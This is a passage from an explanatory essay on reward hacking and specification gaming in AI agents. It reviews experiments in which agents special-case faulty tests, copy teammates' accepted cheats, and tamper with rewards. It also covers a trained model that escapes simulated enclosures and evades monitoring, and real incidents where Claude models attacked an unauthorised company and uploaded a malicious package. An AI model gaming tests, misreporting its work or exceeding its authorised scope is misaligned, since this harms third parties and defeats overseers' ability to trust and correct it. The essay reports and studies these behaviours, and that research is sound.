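The researchers then tried two changes to the prompt. One let the model opt out of an impossible task, for example by skipping it. In the data-entry setting, this reduced the rate of gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well for programming. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, it helped only the models from OpenAI and xAI.

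The other change was an instruction not to use the particular exploit. This lowered the average rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in programming. As the researchers point out, users rarely know in advance which exploit to forbid, so a prohibition would probably work less well in practice.

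### Forbidden shortcuts

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what makes agents break such a prohibition. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. In almost all of the experiments, every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, like the one for the median function. The prompt told agents not to alter or bypass the tests and not to special-case their inputs. It also told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task as specified, so they always had a permitted alternative to cheating.

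Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams that shared a file listing each teammate's earlier code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The teams' instructions also defined "accepted" as passing the visible tests. The results below come from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Working alone, with the sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) |
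| In a team with an empty file, without the sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| In a team's first round, with an empty file and the sentence | 133 of 408 (33%) |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| In a team, after seeing only honest work | 4% |

Working in a team therefore mattered less at the start than one sentence about the grader. Many more agents broke the prohibition when the prompt included that sentence, even though it only describes which submissions will get a label and the prohibition remains in the same prompt.

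The gap between 94% and 4% might exist partly because some problems are easier to cheat on than others. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled for this by planting the contents of the file. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

Vaid considers two reasons an agent might copy a teammate's cheat. The label may act as permission, or the code may simply show a method that works. To separate them, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied a cheat labeled as accepted, but only 68% did when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The label therefore affects copying, but so does seeing the method, since 68% is still far above the rate for agents working alone. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw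 them still cheated.

Honest teammates could reduce cheating if they spoke up early. When the file contained an unlabelled cheat, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the existing cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if it was already labelled "accepted".

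Cheating also carried over to new problems, but only under some conditions. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem that started from an empty file, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and the rest in 2%. But none of 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on the second problem.

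Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied exploits from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't establish that Anthropic's models are immune. Most of Vaid's experiments also used a single model, with a first cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them used programming problems.

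### Rates in current models

Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests the safety of AI systems, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes a reward-hacking benchmark. Its announcement names five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic as having the lowest rates, all between 0.7% and 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates for particular models over 25 scenarios:

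| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

At least in these scenarios, then, some current models rarely game and others do so in most attempts. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI laboratories, but says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps editorial control.

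These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. Claude Opus 5.5 gamed in 4.1% of Gray Swan's attempts and in none of Vaid's. In one of Vaid's experiments, none of 155 gpt-5.6-luna agents in teams of seven cheated when the shared file was empty, while in another, every agent of the same model cheated when the file contained three accepted cheats. A company that wants to know how its own agents will behave has to test them with its own instructions and graders.

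### Training on flawed tasks

Reinforcement learning trains agents in environments that each combine a task, a workspace and a grader. Many environments have faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during one training run. In one public environment, the feedback contained the names of hidden tests, and in another, the agent could find the official solution in the code's history.

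Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports similar problems. In spring 2026, the company stopped changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for reasons ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. In February, it had undone three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

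To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that the company knew were exploitable. It then put the model in simulations where another language model generated the result of every action. One simulation drew on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The trained model broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, evade safety monitoring to cheat, and, to satisfy a grader, give advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Cheating on flawed tasks had therefore generalised to much more harmful ways of getting a high score.

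According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model did no worse than an ordinary Claude model on safety tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it to. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader visible.

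This is narrower than the result of a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, described on the same blog. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The difference is partly reassuring, because people can leave graders out of most conversations. But companies often give agents work that has a visible test suite, and a model may also mistake an ordinary task for a graded one, as Mythos Preview did when it imagined a reviewer.

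Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their faults, so the experiment shows what concentrated exposure to bad environments can cause, but not how much damage a few cause among thousands of good ones. Anthropic suspects imperfections in its environments contributed to its own incidents, but says cheating in training is not the sole cause of misbehaviour. It also found that adding environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce reward hacking.

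### Giving permission in the prompt

Evans and colleagues noticed that the harm from training a model to write insecure code depended on the stated reason for the request. If the user asked for the code for a cybersecurity class, the model could learn to supply it without becoming harmful in general. Inoculation prompting applies this idea to reward hacking. Developers train the model with a prompt that permits the exploit, then leave out that permission after training.

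Prompts about exploiting tests can range from encouragement to condemnation. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists five versions. One asks the model to exploit the tests whenever it can, because this helps the developers find weaknesses. Another says the model's only goal is to pass the grading script. A neutral version only describes the exploits, a fourth forbids them, and the harshest adds that only dangerously misaligned AI systems would use them.

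The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes 2025 experiments at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to manipulate the rewards, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage work. Prompts that strictly prohibited reward manipulation made the deception and sabotage worse, while prompts that presented it as acceptable largely prevented them.

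A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a model's behaviour comes from two tendencies. In 90% of attempts it does what the prompt allows, and in the other 10% it seeks a high score whatever the prompt says. When it is seeking a high score, it uses the exploit 90% of the time. If the prompt forbids the exploit, the obedient tendency uses it only 1% of the time, perhaps by mistake. The share of rewarded exploits that come from score-seeking is then

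(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

so rewarding exploits mainly strengthens the tendency to ignore the prompt. If the prompt permits the exploit, the obedient tendency might use it 90% of the time too. The share is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10%

which is no more than at the start, so training has no reason to favour score-seeking over obedience. A real network doesn't contain two separate tendencies with fixed shares, but the example shows how the same action and the same reward can teach different lessons under different instructions.

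An instruction is therefore part of the specification during training, even if the grader never reads it. If the grader rewards what the instruction forbids, the model learns that it can ignore prohibitions. Permitting the exploit removes this conflict, and the exploit no longer counts as gaming because the developer has allowed it. The model still learns how to exploit tests, so fixing the grader is the better remedy when developers know about the fault.

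The permission may need to be in the prompt itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to give a model the same message as background knowledge by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by special-casing inputs or by ending the program before any test ran. Reward hacking still led to wider misbehaviour.

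In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that merely discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards could raise or lower the amount of hacking (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). A developer's written account of its model may therefore influence the model's behaviour without acting as a direct instruction. This also matters for constitutions, because training on a document and putting a sentence in a prompt are different ways of specifying the same thing.

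### Impossible tasks and silent instructions

Whether special-casing a faulty test is gaming depends on what the user has said. In Vaid's experiments it clearly was, because the prompt forbade special-casing and offered the agents a way to stop. The agents gamed the test suite, but they disobeyed the written instruction rather than gaming it. If a user writes only "make all ten tests pass", an agent that adds the special case has done what was asked, and some users may want that. Most users who ask for a median function do not, and an agent that understands this can pass nine tests and report that the tenth is faulty.

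Even when a task is impossible, a model can often avoid gaming it by reporting the problem honestly. In the data-entry setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not count an answer as gaming if the model indicated that the task description was missing. If a model says that a file was empty instead of inventing a summary, the user can decide what to do.

Other cases remain ambiguous. If a prompt reveals that the grader gives the most points for a wrong answer, the user may want either the right answer or the points. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may contain such ambiguities, but respond that at least one model had a low gaming rate in most settings, which suggests that a model could recognise the intended behaviour.

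Automatic methods for detecting gaming face the same difficulty. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three: hidden tests, a language model that judges the code, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. But no detector can settle a case in which people disagree about what the instruction meant. Vaid also had to decide what counted as gaming, and treated code as honest if it used a general formula that happened to fit the faulty test.

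Leaving something out of the instructions can matter far more than it does for a median function. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

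During an exercise with a fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it, and attacked it. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearer instruction would probably have helped in this case.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran the case with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. A gap in the prompt therefore doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

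Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After the longer investigation, it judged that they also showed misalignment, namely biased reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. They aren't all specification gaming, since an agent that attacks a company and never finds the secret text has not met even the letter of its task. But attacking outside systems isn't acceptable just because an instruction doesn't mention them, just as a shopping list without prices doesn't permit theft. People fill such gaps with a great deal of shared understanding, and a developer's document is partly an attempt to supply it.

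Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its models to confirm that every task has a solution, to state which systems are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies even if a connection is available. "You do not have internet access" only describes the environment, so if it is false, it doesn't specify what the agent should do with the connection. Similarly, an "if-then" formula requires nothing when its "if" part is false.
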